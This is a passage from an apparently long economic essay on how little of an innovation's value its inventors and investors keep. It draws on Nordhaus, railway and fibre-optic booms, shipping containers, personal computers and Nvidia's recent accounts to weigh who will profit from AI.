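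The historical estimate is not very sensitive to the assumed λ of 20%. Nordhaus's regressions roughly fix the ratio of α to λ, so if innovators lost their advantage faster than he assumed, they must also have kept more at first. With the regression described above, the innovators' share of the total gain is 1.9% if λ is 10% and 2.9% if λ is 40%. The estimates in the table for AI vary much more because they change either α or λ while holding the other fixed.

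The regressions themselves are a bigger weakness. Productivity and profits both rise in economic booms, even without innovation, which probably makes α look too high. But the regressions would miss the profits of a firm with a lasting monopoly, which may be high every year whether or not productivity is growing quickly. Innovations from abroad also raise American productivity without adding to American profits, which makes α look too low. It is unclear which of these errors is largest. Lasting monopolies have probably become more important since the data end in 2001, because the large technology platforms grew after that.

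### Profits and spillovers since 2001

Some economists think profits have risen greatly since the period Nordhaus studied. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated markups, meaning how far firms' prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. They found that the average markup in the United States rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in recent years, and that the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8%. The median firm's markup didn't change. The increase came from firms with already high markups, often called superstar firms, which raised them further and took a larger share of sales. If innovation explains their success, the leading innovators may now keep far more than 2% of the gains.

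But markups may have risen much less than that. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the earlier study had dropped 27% of the available observations. When they restored these observations, markups rose less until late in the period, and almost all of the increase was in finance and insurance rather than technology. De Loecker and Eeckhout have replied to this criticism, and in a survey of the field, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, they maintain that markups and profit rates have risen in the United States and around the world.

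Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, explain how researchers can reach such different results from the same data. The usual method treats the markup as whatever remains after accounting for the firm's technology, so any mistake about the technology looks like a change in the markup.

Using a different calculation, the economist Simcha Barkai also estimated a large increase in profits, from 2.2% of American GDP in 1984 to 15.7% in 2014, according to the economics blog ProMarket. That increase alone is about 20 to 30 times the Schumpeterian profits that Nordhaus found. But a firm can also raise its profits by buying up its rivals, so higher profits don't prove that innovators keep more of what they create.

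Studies of R&D measure this more directly, by comparing a firm's gains from its research with society's. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, used data on 1,985 American firms up to 2015. They separately estimated how much a firm's research helps companies that work on similar technology, which can learn from it, and how much it reduces sales at companies that sell similar products. They estimated that an additional dollar of R&D returned 14% a year to the firm that spent it and 58% to society, so the firm received about a quarter of the benefit.

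That share doesn't seem to have grown in the platform era. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the study, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen reported that the return to society had risen from three times the firm's return to four times. This suggests that innovators' share had fallen from a third to a quarter, though in the later version they describe the spillovers as roughly constant.

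Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, puts the share lower still, arguing that the usual method exaggerates what an innovator gains by taking customers from its rivals. That method counts the full price of the output the rivals lose as the innovator's gain, but the innovator has to hire workers to produce that output and lower its price to sell it. After correcting for this, Okumura found that society's return on R&D by American firms with patents was 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under the usual method. This lowers the innovator's share from 38% to 16%.

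Counting patents instead of money gives a higher figure. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) describes a study by Myers and Lanahan of small firms that received research grants from the US Department of Energy. For every patent these firms produced, other inventors produced three more by building on the same knowledge. Myers and Lanahan concluded that the original innovators captured between 25% and 50% of the technological value. This estimate measures who makes the inventions and leaves out the customers who benefit from using them.

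All of these shares are much larger than 2.2%, partly because the studies of R&D returns include the normal return on research spending. Jones and Summers point out that such studies also largely leave out benefits to others that appear in distant industries or many years later. A general-purpose technology produces many benefits of both kinds. The evidence since 2001 is therefore consistent with a few very profitable innovators, but it doesn't overturn Nordhaus's conclusion that most of the gain goes to others.

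### The alchemist fallacy

Technology shares rose sharply in the late 1990s, before the telecoms and internet crash, and many investors expected rapid innovation to bring rapid growth in profits. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on a mistake he named after the alchemists.

Harford (2015), in *It's tough turning ideas into gold*, describes the mistaken belief that gold would stay precious even if someone found a simple way to make it from lead. Glass lost its value once it became easy to make. The Egyptians used a rare natural glass from the Sahara in jewellery for Tutankhamun's tomb. People later learned to make glass from ordinary sand, and Venice tried to protect its glassmakers' secrets by forbidding them to leave, on pain of death. Some left anyway, and glass is now so cheap that we throw away empty bottles. Harford puts Nordhaus's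 estimate of the innovators' share of the gains from 1948 to 2001 at 3.7%, which hardly changes the argument.

Nordhaus had already shown in 2004 how much the fallacy could matter to investors. He imagined that computers, software and communications made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion, and that their productivity began to grow by 15% a year. This would create about $75 billion of new benefits in the first year. If the firms could keep 90% of the gains and their advantage eroded slowly, their market value would rise by $5.8 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, it would rise by only $410 billion. The paper gives the higher share as 90% in the main text but 50% in a footnote. Both are far above any share Nordhaus found in the data.

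He thought that internet firms might keep even less than the average innovator, because imitators could enter the market easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. In the 1980s, a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have needed many scholars and editors and a major publishing operation. By 2004, companies could distribute an encyclopaedia online for almost nothing, and some gave theirs away. Similarly, AI models are expensive to train, but an open-weight model costs almost nothing to copy.

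The fallacy is about the value of a whole industry, and a few firms can still do extremely well. Amazon's shares lost most of their value in the crash, but the company later became one of the most valuable in the world. An investor in 1999 could have been right about Amazon and still have paid far too much for technology shares in general.

Firms keep so little of the value of their research that they do less of it than would be best for society. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, suggests that share manias may help make up the shortfall by pouring money into new technologies, so society may benefit even when investors overpay.

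## Railways and fibre-optic cable: investors who paid for what others used

The 2% share of the gain that Nordhaus estimated is an average, and investors in a new technology can do much worse. Investors in British railways in the 1840s and in US fibre-optic cable around 2000 paid for huge networks that the public used for decades, and many lost most of their money.

### The Railway Mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. By 1844 the country had about 2,100 miles of line, and the established companies were paying rising dividends. Promoters rushed to propose more lines. A new railway needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and between 1844 and 1846 Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of line, though companies never built some of it.

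*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment in 1847 at £44 million, which was 7.3% of GDP and nearly as much as the national government spent. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024) puts investment over the whole Mania at 15–20% of a year's GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will take 3.6% of GDP a year for eight years. That is a lower peak than the railways reached but a larger total, about 29% of a year's GDP.

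Railway shareholders paid in instalments. An investor might put down £2 for a £50 share and owe the rest whenever the directors called for it. Railway spending peaked two years after share prices did, because shareholders were still liable for the remaining instalments and a half-built line earned nothing.

The new lines cost more and attracted less traffic than promoters had promised. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives figures for the new lines as a group and for one of the worst cases, the East Anglian Railway.

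| | New lines, promised | New lines, actual | East Anglian, promised | East Anglian, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building a mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 | £1,070 | £687 |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5–5% | 12.2% | 3.7% |

Revenue also had to cover fuel and wages. The East Anglian had planned to keep 63% of its revenue as profit. Even if it did, it earned only about 2.4% a year on what it had spent, while government bonds paid more than 3%.

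Across the country, railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million. But mileage grew 2.7-fold, so revenue per mile fell by 23%.

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) compiled weekly prices for the railways that were already running when the Mania began. Their shares rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845, then lost more than half their value by the end of 1850. Dividends rose from 4.4% of the capital paid in to 7.3% in 1847, then fell to 2.9%. An investor who bought at the peak and held until the end of 1850 lost 44%, even with dividends included.

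One of these companies was the York and North Midland, in which Charlotte Brontë held shares. She wrote in 1849 that the shares, issued at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. The parts of its network that Parliament had authorised before the Mania were still earning 7.0% a year, but those authorised in 1845 earned 0.6% and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1%.

The company's chairman, George Hudson, had falsified accounts and stolen from shareholders, and many people blamed fraud for the crash. Odlyzko thinks fraud only hid the losses for a while, because honestly run companies had also built lines that couldn't make a profit.

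Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko argues that reliable contemporary figures showed there would be too little traffic. Campbell compared railway shares with those of 22 other large companies. Judged by current dividends, the railways looked overpriced for 80 weeks. After allowing for actual dividend growth over the next two years, Campbell found that they were not overpriced in any week, but with six years of dividends included, they were overpriced for 41 weeks. Investors had apparently forecast the next two years well and the later ones badly. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, add that very few investors were naive, and that railway insiders invested large sums and did no better than other experienced investors. Expertise therefore did little to protect investors, though Campbell's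 result doesn't excuse their failure to ask what would happen to dividends when the network tripled.

### What railway passengers gained

Economic historians measure the benefit of railways by their social saving, the extra cost of making the same journeys without them. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimated this for passengers in England and Wales, counting the time they saved as well as the fares. First- and second-class passengers would otherwise have gone by coach. Most third-class passengers would have walked, so the railway cost them money but saved them many hours. In 1865 they paid £4.6 million in fares and saved time worth £10.6 million.

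The passenger saving grew from 1.5% of GDP in the early 1840s to about 5% in 1865 and 14% in 1912. These figures overstate the gain, because people would have made fewer journeys on foot. Allowing for this, Leunig put consumer surplus at 2.9% of GDP in 1865 and a little over 6% in 1912. Much of this surplus was leisure time, which GDP leaves out. Goods traffic brought further savings, which Leunig didn't count.

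In 1865, passengers paid about £12.5 million in fares and received £19 million of benefit beyond that, about 60% of the total value of their journeys. The railways' owners received only what was left of the fares after running costs.

In 1850 the average dividend on ordinary railway shares was 1.83%, and by 1858 it had recovered only to 3.06%, about what government bonds paid. By Nordhaus's measure, which counts only profit above a normal return, the lines built during the Railway Mania made a loss. Landowners did better, and the high prices they received for land were one reason British railways cost so much to build.

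### The fibre-optic boom, 1996 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the fibre boom to changes in regulation and technology that made the market very hard to forecast. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition, and new optical equipment let each fibre carry many more signals. Carriers relied on some wildly optimistic forecasts. One myth of the boom, according to Odlyzko, was that internet traffic doubled every three months, which would be 16-fold growth in a year. The true rate was closer to one doubling a year.

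Companies spent about $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks in the United States. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) reports that spending on such networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, and that the telecoms industry worldwide built up more than $1 trillion of debt. Many firms dug along the same routes. Gerena describes how carriers in Washington, D.C., opened so many trenches beside one another's cables that the mayor temporarily banned digging.

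Most of the fibre stayed dark, meaning no one had attached the equipment needed to send signals through it. Estimates of the dark share in 2001 ranged from 80%, in an analysis reported by Channel Futures (2001), to 95%, in the Deseret News headline *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. These figures exaggerate the waste, because extra strands cost little once a trench is open and carriers lay spares on purpose. Some analysts denied that there was a glut, and Channel Futures reported that demand might use up the dark fibre by 2004. But in 2004 only about 11% of the fibre between major American and European cities was in use, according to Wired.

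The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, the Deseret News reported. *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002) found that wholesale capacity was selling for 99% less than when its owners had built their networks two or three years earlier. Many carriers had planned for prices to fall by 10% or more a year, a much smaller drop than the one that came. Some cities had as many as 20 competing sellers.

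Global Crossing had linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries and never made a profit. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.5 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton. WorldCom, which carried a large part of America's internet traffic, filed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in the country's history. It had hidden its losses by recording running costs as capital spending. Williams, 360networks and KPNQwest also failed.

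The cables remained in place, and new owners bought many of them cheaply. Caslon reports an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecoms infrastructure to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, or about 13 cents on the dollar.

Internet companies then grew by using this cheap capacity. Early in 2005 Google was advertising for staff to negotiate purchases of dark fibre. YouTube started that year, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Both services would have been far more expensive to run at 1999 prices. Indian software firms and call centres used the undersea cables to serve American customers. Besides cheap long-distance fibre, online video needed fast connections to people's homes, which telephone and cable companies built separately.

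### Why prices fall below the cost of building

A network is expensive to build and cheap to run. Suppose one between two cities costs $100 million to build, and its investors need $10 million a year to recover their money and earn a normal return. Each circuit costs $10,000 a year to run, and customers want 100 circuits. If four companies build networks at the same time, each will sell about 25 circuits, although any one of the networks could supply all 100.

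| Situation | Circuits sold by each network | Price per circuit that covers all costs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 100 | $110,000 |
| Four networks | 25 | $410,000 |
| Four networks, each resold for a tenth of its cost | 25 | $50,000 |
| One resold network, after the others close | 100 | $20,000 |

With four networks, no company can charge $410,000, because all four have spare circuits and undercut one another towards the running cost of $10,000, like the competing sellers in the $100 example. At a price of $20,000, each has $250,000 a year left after running costs, but its investors need $10 million. Closing a network wouldn't help its investors, because they can't get the $100 million back.

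A company that has borrowed the money can't pay its lenders and goes bankrupt. The lenders sell the network for, say, $10 million. The new owner needs only $1 million a year and can profit at prices that would ruin anyone who paid the full cost. Beckert quotes the head of one network company as saying bankruptcy "will almost become a business necessity in order to compete".

Each company's decision to build may have been reasonable, since a larger network costs less per customer, but Noam argues that together these decisions produce far too much capacity. The survivors then merge until they can raise prices, which eventually attracts new builders. By 2005 the five largest American telecoms firms took about 60% of the industry's revenue.

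Buying at a discount wasn't always profitable either. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing in 2003, but the business kept losing money for most of the decade. A discount is also worth most on assets that last, and AI chips lose their value much faster than track and cable, which can last for decades.

The British railways fit only part of this pattern. Leunig found that fares per mile were very stable from the late 1840s to 1865, so shareholders suffered mainly from high building costs and low traffic. Railway bankruptcies were also almost unknown in Britain before 1866. In 1850 ordinary shares supplied about 62% of the companies' capital, and a company that can't pay a dividend doesn't have to close. The original shareholders kept their lines but earned very little from them. American railways borrowed more, and large parts of the industry went through bankruptcy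 several times in the 19th century.

### Perez's two phases

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from episodes like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identified five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century, and divided each into two periods. In the first, installation, investors pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure, increasingly in the hope of quick gains on shares, until the market crashes. Governments then often reform finance and regulation. In the second, deployment, established businesses spread the technology through the rest of the economy, and profits come more from using the infrastructure than from speculating on it.

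The 1840s fit Perez's theory well. After the crash, Britain entered a long boom, and its GDP grew by about 40% between 1850 and 1860. Fibre fits partly, since the companies that used it prospered after the crash of 2000. But the broad prosperity that Perez expected from deployment was slow to come, and productivity growth was weak in the 2010s. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one long turning point, and that flexibility makes her theory hard to disprove.

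Electricity fits Perez's account less well. She places it in a revolution that began in 1875 and was mature by the First World War, but American factories made their largest gains from electricity after 1915.

Odlyzko objects that even British railways don't follow the pattern. Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years. The one in the 1830s made money for its investors. The one in the 1860s was about as large in money terms as that of the 1840s, even though it came during what should have been the deployment period. He thinks these episodes cast doubt on long-cycle theories in general.

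The theory is therefore a useful reminder that a technology can keep spreading after a crash, but a poor guide to when a crash will come. Even the phase AI belongs to is unclear. In a 2024 essay, Perez described AI as part of the computing revolution that began in 1971, which would put today's data-centre boom in the deployment phase.

### Early investors who did well

Railway investors in the 1830s faced many of the same problems as those in the 1840s. They committed more than 8% of GDP, and cost overruns roughly doubled the bill. Shareholders had put £18.0 million into a large group of the main railways, excluding three lines on the best routes, that was worth £14.9 million on the stock market in January 1840.

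But traffic grew, and by the mid-1840s most of these shareholders were earning more than they could have elsewhere. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) follows an investor in the London and South Western Railway who bought one £50 share and took up every later offer of new shares. By the end of 1843, the investor had paid in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172. By late 1844, the shares were paying dividends of nearly 10% a year on the money invested.

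Costs overran badly in both decades, so the main difference was revenue. The lines of the 1830s connected the largest cities first and had few rivals. Those of the 1840s often served smaller places or took traffic from existing railways nearby. Early investors in a network can do well if their route is good and has no competition, but their success encourages others to build.

Returns also depended on the type of investment and the price investors paid. Railway bonds and preference shares, which companies had to pay before ordinary shareholders, returned about 5% in 1850 and 4.6% in 1858, with almost no defaults. Lenders to the fibre companies had no such protection, because the companies had borrowed heavily against revenue that never came. Campbell cites research finding that British railway shares gave quite attractive returns between 1870 and the late 1890s because investors could buy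 them cheaply.

Some early internet companies became far more valuable than the networks they ran on. Google raised $25 million from venture capitalists in 1999, a small fraction of Global Crossing's debts, and was worth about $23 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2004. It bought computers and network capacity as they got cheaper, so the price collapse that ruined the carriers lowered its costs. Its search engine also improved as more people used it, which made it hard for newcomers to match. Most internet companies founded in those years had the same cheap capacity but nothing so hard to copy, and many failed.

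Having time to wait also mattered. For most of the first two and a half years, London and South Western shares were worth less than their owners had paid in. The railways of the 1830s had raised about three-quarters of their money from shareholders, who could complain but had to keep paying the instalments due on their shares. If lenders had supplied most of the money, they might have forced a sale before the trains were full.

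## Shipping containers and microprocessors: when customers gain and when inventors do

In *AI Will Not Make You Rich*, an essay published by Colossus in September 2025, the retired venture investor Jerry Neumann tries to explain why only some new technologies make fortunes. He contrasts the microprocessor, which puts a computer's processor on a single chip, with the shipping container, which he expects AI to resemble. Microprocessors enriched thousands of founders, employees and investors. Containers also transformed the world economy, but Neumann finds only one founder and one investor who clearly grew rich from them, and the founder later went bankrupt.

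### Malcom McLean's container ships

A typical cargo ship of the 1950s carried about 200,000 separate crates, bags and barrels, and dockworkers stowed them by hand. Marc Levinson's *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time* (2017) reports that moving goods across an ocean often cost 15% or 20% of their value. His history of the container, *The Box* (2006), cites a 1959 estimate that 60–75% of the cost of sea transport came from what happened while the ship was at the dock.

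Malcom McLean, who owned a large American trucking company, proposed to lift the bodies off trucks and stack them on ships. Regulations barred trucking companies from owning ships, so in 1955 he sold his company and bought a barely profitable shipping line, which became Sea-Land. In April 1956 its ship the Ideal-X left Newark for Houston with 58 containers.

Neumann describes how McLean started cheaply, converting surplus ships from the Second World War and choosing the declining coastal trade, where he had little competition. A few other shipping lines followed cautiously, but strikes held them back until employers agreed in the early 1960s to compensate dockworkers who lost work. Each line also used its own container size and its own corner fittings, which the cranes gripped. McLean's company, Sea-Land, had patented its fittings, but he eventually let the whole industry use the patents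 for free.

The savings from containers became obvious when container ships began crossing the Atlantic in 1966. *The Box* reports that one shipping line spent $2.00 to $2.50 a ton to load containers, compared with $16 for ordinary cargo. If only one line had owned container ships, it could have kept most of that saving of about $14 a ton. But any large line could buy them, and nearly all did. Neumann puts spending on container ships between 1967 and 1972 at about $10 billion, or $80 billion in 2025 money.

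Container capacity soon exceeded demand. The route from Japan to the American West Coast had no commercial container service until September 1967. By the end of 1968, seven companies were competing for less than 7,000 tons of eastbound freight a month. At 20 tons to a container, one of Sea-Land's larger ships could have carried a month's freight in one voyage. Much more cargo came later, but the lines cut their rates to fill the space, as the fibre companies had to do with their cables, because a ship costs nearly as much to sail half empty as full. The rate war led to mergers and cartels.

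McLean sold Sea-Land to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig, who had bought shares at $8.50 in 1965, sold them for $50. R.J. Reynolds was disappointed with its purchase. McLean returned to the industry in 1978 by buying United States Lines, and ordered a dozen very large, fuel-efficient ships. Oil prices then plunged, which left him with the wrong ships, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1986.

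### Who gained from cheap shipping

Businesses with goods to ship gained quickly. A maker of office machines near Chicago found that containers reached inland Europe in an average of twelve days. It also spent less on packaging, lost less to theft, and paid 25% less for insurance. Carmakers such as Toyota and Honda could have parts delivered just when they needed them and keep smaller inventories.

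Neumann thinks retailers that sold at low prices and high volume gained most. IKEA's flat-packed furniture fitted neatly into containers, and the company grew from a provincial Scandinavian firm in 1972 into the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to hold less stock. But their competitors could use cheap shipping too. Furniture makers in North Carolina imported cheap pieces from China to compete with IKEA, and their Chinese suppliers eventually replaced them. Neumann also blames containers for the decline of the department store chain Sears, though it had many other problems.

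Much of the saving therefore passed to shoppers, as it does in the $100 example when a business's rivals adopt the same service. *The Box* cites a study that found the variety of imported goods available to Americans quadrupled between 1972 and 2002. The extra choice was worth nearly 3% of the economy to consumers, and official statistics missed it. Containers were one cause of that trade, along with lower tariffs and the growth of Asian industry.

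Many customers had to wait for the full benefit because American regulators set the rates for trucks and trains, and cartels set many of the rates for ships. *Predicting the effects of AI on labor markets* (Greenspun, 2026) estimates that this delayed the gains by 15 to 20 years, until the 1980s. Dockworkers' unions also took a share, because they could close the ports, but workers without a strong union got nothing. Levinson describes the dockworkers' agreements as a rare case in which employers had to share the profits of automation with the people whose work it replaced.

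### Why computer makers ignored the personal computer

Intel invented the microprocessor in 1971 so that it wouldn't have to design new chips for every desktop calculator. Hobbyists realised they could use it to build their own computers. Neumann emphasises the importance of price. Intel's 8080 had a list price of $360, but in about 1975 a rival, MOS Technologies, began selling a microprocessor for $25. Steve Wozniak could then afford to build the prototype of the first Apple computer.

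IBM, Hewlett-Packard and DEC, which dominated the computer industry, showed no interest in small computers because their customers weren't asking for them. It wasn't clear what the machines were for, and as late as 1979 Apple's advertisements asked owners what they did with theirs. The spreadsheet came out that year and gave businesses a reason to buy one. IBM introduced its own personal computer in August 1981, after Apple had raised $100 million by selling shares to the public. Neumann believes Apple wouldn't have survived if IBM had entered the market in 1979.

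Most of the new computer makers still failed. IBM had bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, which remained free to sell the same software to others. Companies such as Compaq made computers that ran the same programs as IBM's, and competition pushed down computer prices. Nearly all these companies needed Microsoft's software and most used Intel's chips, so those two suppliers kept much of the industry's profit.

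Investors in components had mixed results too. Dave Marquardt invested in the disk-drive maker Seagate in 1980 and made 40 times his money when it went public a year later. Others put about $270 million into disk drives over the next three years. By 1983 more than 70 companies were making them, and their valuations collapsed. The microprocessor made some inventors and investors very rich, but many others who backed it did badly.

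### Neumann's argument about AI

Neumann's argument has three steps:

1. Inventors and their investors make large profits when a technology takes established companies by surprise and many people can experiment with it cheaply, without anyone's permission.
2. AI surprised nobody who had capital, and people who experiment with it mostly depend on models that large companies control.
3. Competition therefore starts at once. A few large companies end up owning the model developers, and customers receive most of the gain.

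In Perez's terms, Neumann places AI at the end of the computing revolution. He advises investors to avoid model developers and most application companies, and to favor businesses in fields such as healthcare, education and finance that will use AI to cut prices and sell more. He repeated the argument that November on the Odd Lots podcast episode *Jerry Neumann on the Problem With Investing in AI Right Now* (2025), and said he wasn't investing in AI himself.

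### Surprise doesn't explain the difference

*The Box* contradicts Neumann's claim that the container surprised nobody and that every business with interests at stake had a plan "immediately". Shipping executives generally believed that containers would never carry more than a tenth of America's foreign trade. At the start of 1965, containers carried only about 8% of general cargo on the West Coast, and most manufacturers and retailers moved their goods much as before. Even a leader of the International Container Bureau, which had promoted containers for decades, later admitted that its experts hadn't understood what was happening in America.

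McLean therefore had a longer head start over most of his large competitors than the personal computer makers had over IBM.

| | Containers | Personal computers |
|---|---|---|
| Early commercial product | McLean's service, 1956 | The Altair, 1975 |
| Large companies enter | About 1965 | IBM, 1981 |
| Head start | About nine years | About six years |
| Shared standard | Corner fittings, free to all | Microsoft's operating system, which makers had to license |

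The last row probably explains more than the head start does. Everyone who wanted to sell an IBM-compatible computer had to deal with Microsoft, while anyone with enough money could buy container ships. As Teece's account would predict, the profit went to the firm that owned something scarce. A reader on the technology forum Hacker News (2025) took Neumann to mean that large companies' inertia is the only serious protection newcomers have ever had. Such inertia protected McLean for nine years but didn't give Sea-Land a lasting advantage.

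Inventors can also profit from a technology that others already know about. Investors in Britain's railways of the 1830s did well even though the railways were widely known. Google started in 1998, when every large technology company was already watching the internet.

Neumann could answer that Google came at an earlier stage of the computing revolution, when new firms still had room to grow. But the argument then depends on which stage AI has reached, and people disagree about that. *AI will not make you rich*, duncan.dev's short reply to the essay, compares today's market with the web in the late 1990s, the period that produced Google.

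### Whether AI surprised anyone

Some companies with capital anticipated the rise of AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot. Google was slow to turn a technology it understood into a product, much as the shipping lines knew about containers but doubted they would be profitable.

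Anthropic is the hardest case for Neumann to explain. Founded in 2021, it was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on computing by 2026. It could hardly have grown so large if established companies had left no room for newcomers. However, Amazon and Google supplied much of its early capital, which partly fits Neumann's forecast that the largest technology companies would fund and own the surviving developers. Its size also doesn't show how much profit it will keep, since Sea-Land grew quickly too before the rate war.

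In *Will AI be the basis of many future industrial fortunes*, a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one reader objected that nobody had to spend $10 billion or $100 billion to start making containers. That is true of McLean, who began with second-hand ships. The industry as a whole spent heavily later, when it bought new ships. Training a leading AI model is expensive from the start, which keeps out small competitors but not the large companies that worry Neumann.

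### Cheap experiment with AI

Neumann sets too strict a condition when he says AI might start a new revolution once anyone can build and train a language model on a laptop. Wozniak bought his processor for $25 rather than making it. Similarly, a programmer can now rent a far better model than the best of 2023 for very little, or download an open-weight model and change it without asking permission.

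People are already experimenting with AI. In the Hacker News discussion, a hobbyist who had always struggled to find artwork for video games described making it with AI in about an hour. An investor quoted by Fortune (2025) said new companies were reaching large sales with far fewer staff than before.

But renting a model differs from buying a chip. Intel couldn't take back a processor or raise its price after selling it. As another reader in the discussion pointed out, a model developer can raise its price, cut off a customer or launch a competing product. Users of open-weight models avoid most of this risk because they can keep running a model they have downloaded.

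Cheap experimentation also makes it easier for everyone else to start a company. A third reader thought AI was a great help to founders but worried that with so many of them, each would find it harder to get noticed. If ten people can build the same application in a week, its inventor may profit no more than the disk-drive makers did in 1983. Neumann is probably wrong that people can't experiment widely with AI, but most of the gain could still go to customers.

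### Whether competition will last

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, reaches a conclusion similar to Neumann's. He expects model developers to resemble airlines, which have high costs, intense competition and small margins, according to Fortune (2026). The Chinese developer Zhipu can now match American models at finding security bugs, according to the same article, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's products remain better at other tasks.

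Neumann's forecast that customers will gain most is in some tension with his view that only a few AI companies will survive, because a few companies can often avoid competing on price. The shipping lines tried to do so through cartels. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) argues that developers can escape price competition by moving into applications, where customers may find it hard to leave. Neumann also expects developers to take over applications, but he still thinks customers will gain most. Whether they do depends on how easily they can switch developers. A shipper could send its next container with another line, but a company that has built its records and daily work around one developer's software would find it much harder to change.

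Other replies mostly disagreed about where the fortunes would be made. One reader in the Hacker News discussion accepted that AI's builders might earn low profit margins, but expected great wealth for those who reorganise industries around cheaper AI, as Walmart did with cheaper shipping. *Where will value be created by AI* contrasted the essay with a British investor's opposite argument from a week earlier. The investor thought there had never been a better time to challenge established companies, because AI use was growing fast and most of the market had not yet adopted it.

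Two cases are also too few to establish a rule, and Neumann chose a pair that differed sharply. The investor Elad Gil makes a rougher but wider comparison in *AI*. He estimates that startups captured perhaps 60–70% of the value from the first wave of internet businesses, while established companies captured most of the value from mobile phones and nearly all of it from earlier forms of AI. These are guesses, but they suggest that the outcome can vary widely even within the computing revolution. Mobile phones fit Neumann's rule especially badly. The iPhone surprised Nokia and BlackBerry, then the leading phone makers, yet the largest winners were Apple and Google, which were already big companies in neighbouring industries.

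## Nvidia and its suppliers: profit from scarce chips

Nvidia's position in AI is similar to that of Intel and Microsoft in personal computing, and no other company has reported nearly as much profit from AI. It designs its processors but doesn't manufacture them, so it depends on a few suppliers that also earn high profits.

### Nvidia's accounts

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that about $25 of every $100 in revenue went on manufacturing and components. About $8 more went on research, sales and administration, and Nvidia kept $56 after tax.

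| Quarter to late October | Revenue | Gross margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $7.1 billion | 65% | $2.5 billion |
| 2022 | $5.9 billion | 54% | $0.7 billion |
| 2023 | $18.1 billion | 74% | $9.2 billion |
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 75% | $19.3 billion |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73% | $31.9 billion |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 75% | $65.3 billion |

Nvidia's profit has risen about 26-fold since 2021. The rise since 2022 is more than 90-fold, but profit was low that year because demand for gaming and cryptocurrency chips had slumped. The gross margin jumped in 2023, which Morningstar took as a sign of pricing power, and has hardly changed since. Nearly all the later growth in profit came from selling more.

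Most of this profit is economic rent, or profit above a normal return on capital. Shareholders had $229 billion invested in Nvidia in July 2026, according to the company's accounts, and a normal return of 10% on that would be about $23 billion a year. At October's rate, Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year. The accounts leave out the value of past research, but even if including it tripled the capital, the rent would be about $190 billion a year, or 0.6% of American GDP. Relative to the economy, that is about as much as all American innovators together earned in Nordhaus's data. The comparison is rough, since foreign customers pay part of Nvidia's profit and a boom may not last.

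The large cloud companies also make huge profits, but much of that profit comes from advertising, retail and older software, and their accounts don't list AI separately. Nvidia's accounts show its AI profits fairly well, because data centres provide 93% of its revenue.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall because memory chips have become much more expensive. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, forecast a margin of 71–72% for the quarter to January 2027, and 72–73% in the following year, once Nvidia's own price rises took effect. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company has since forecast revenue of $130 billion for the January quarter. On that revenue, the fall in margin would cost Nvidia about $4 billion, much of which will go to memory makers.

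### Why customers pay so much

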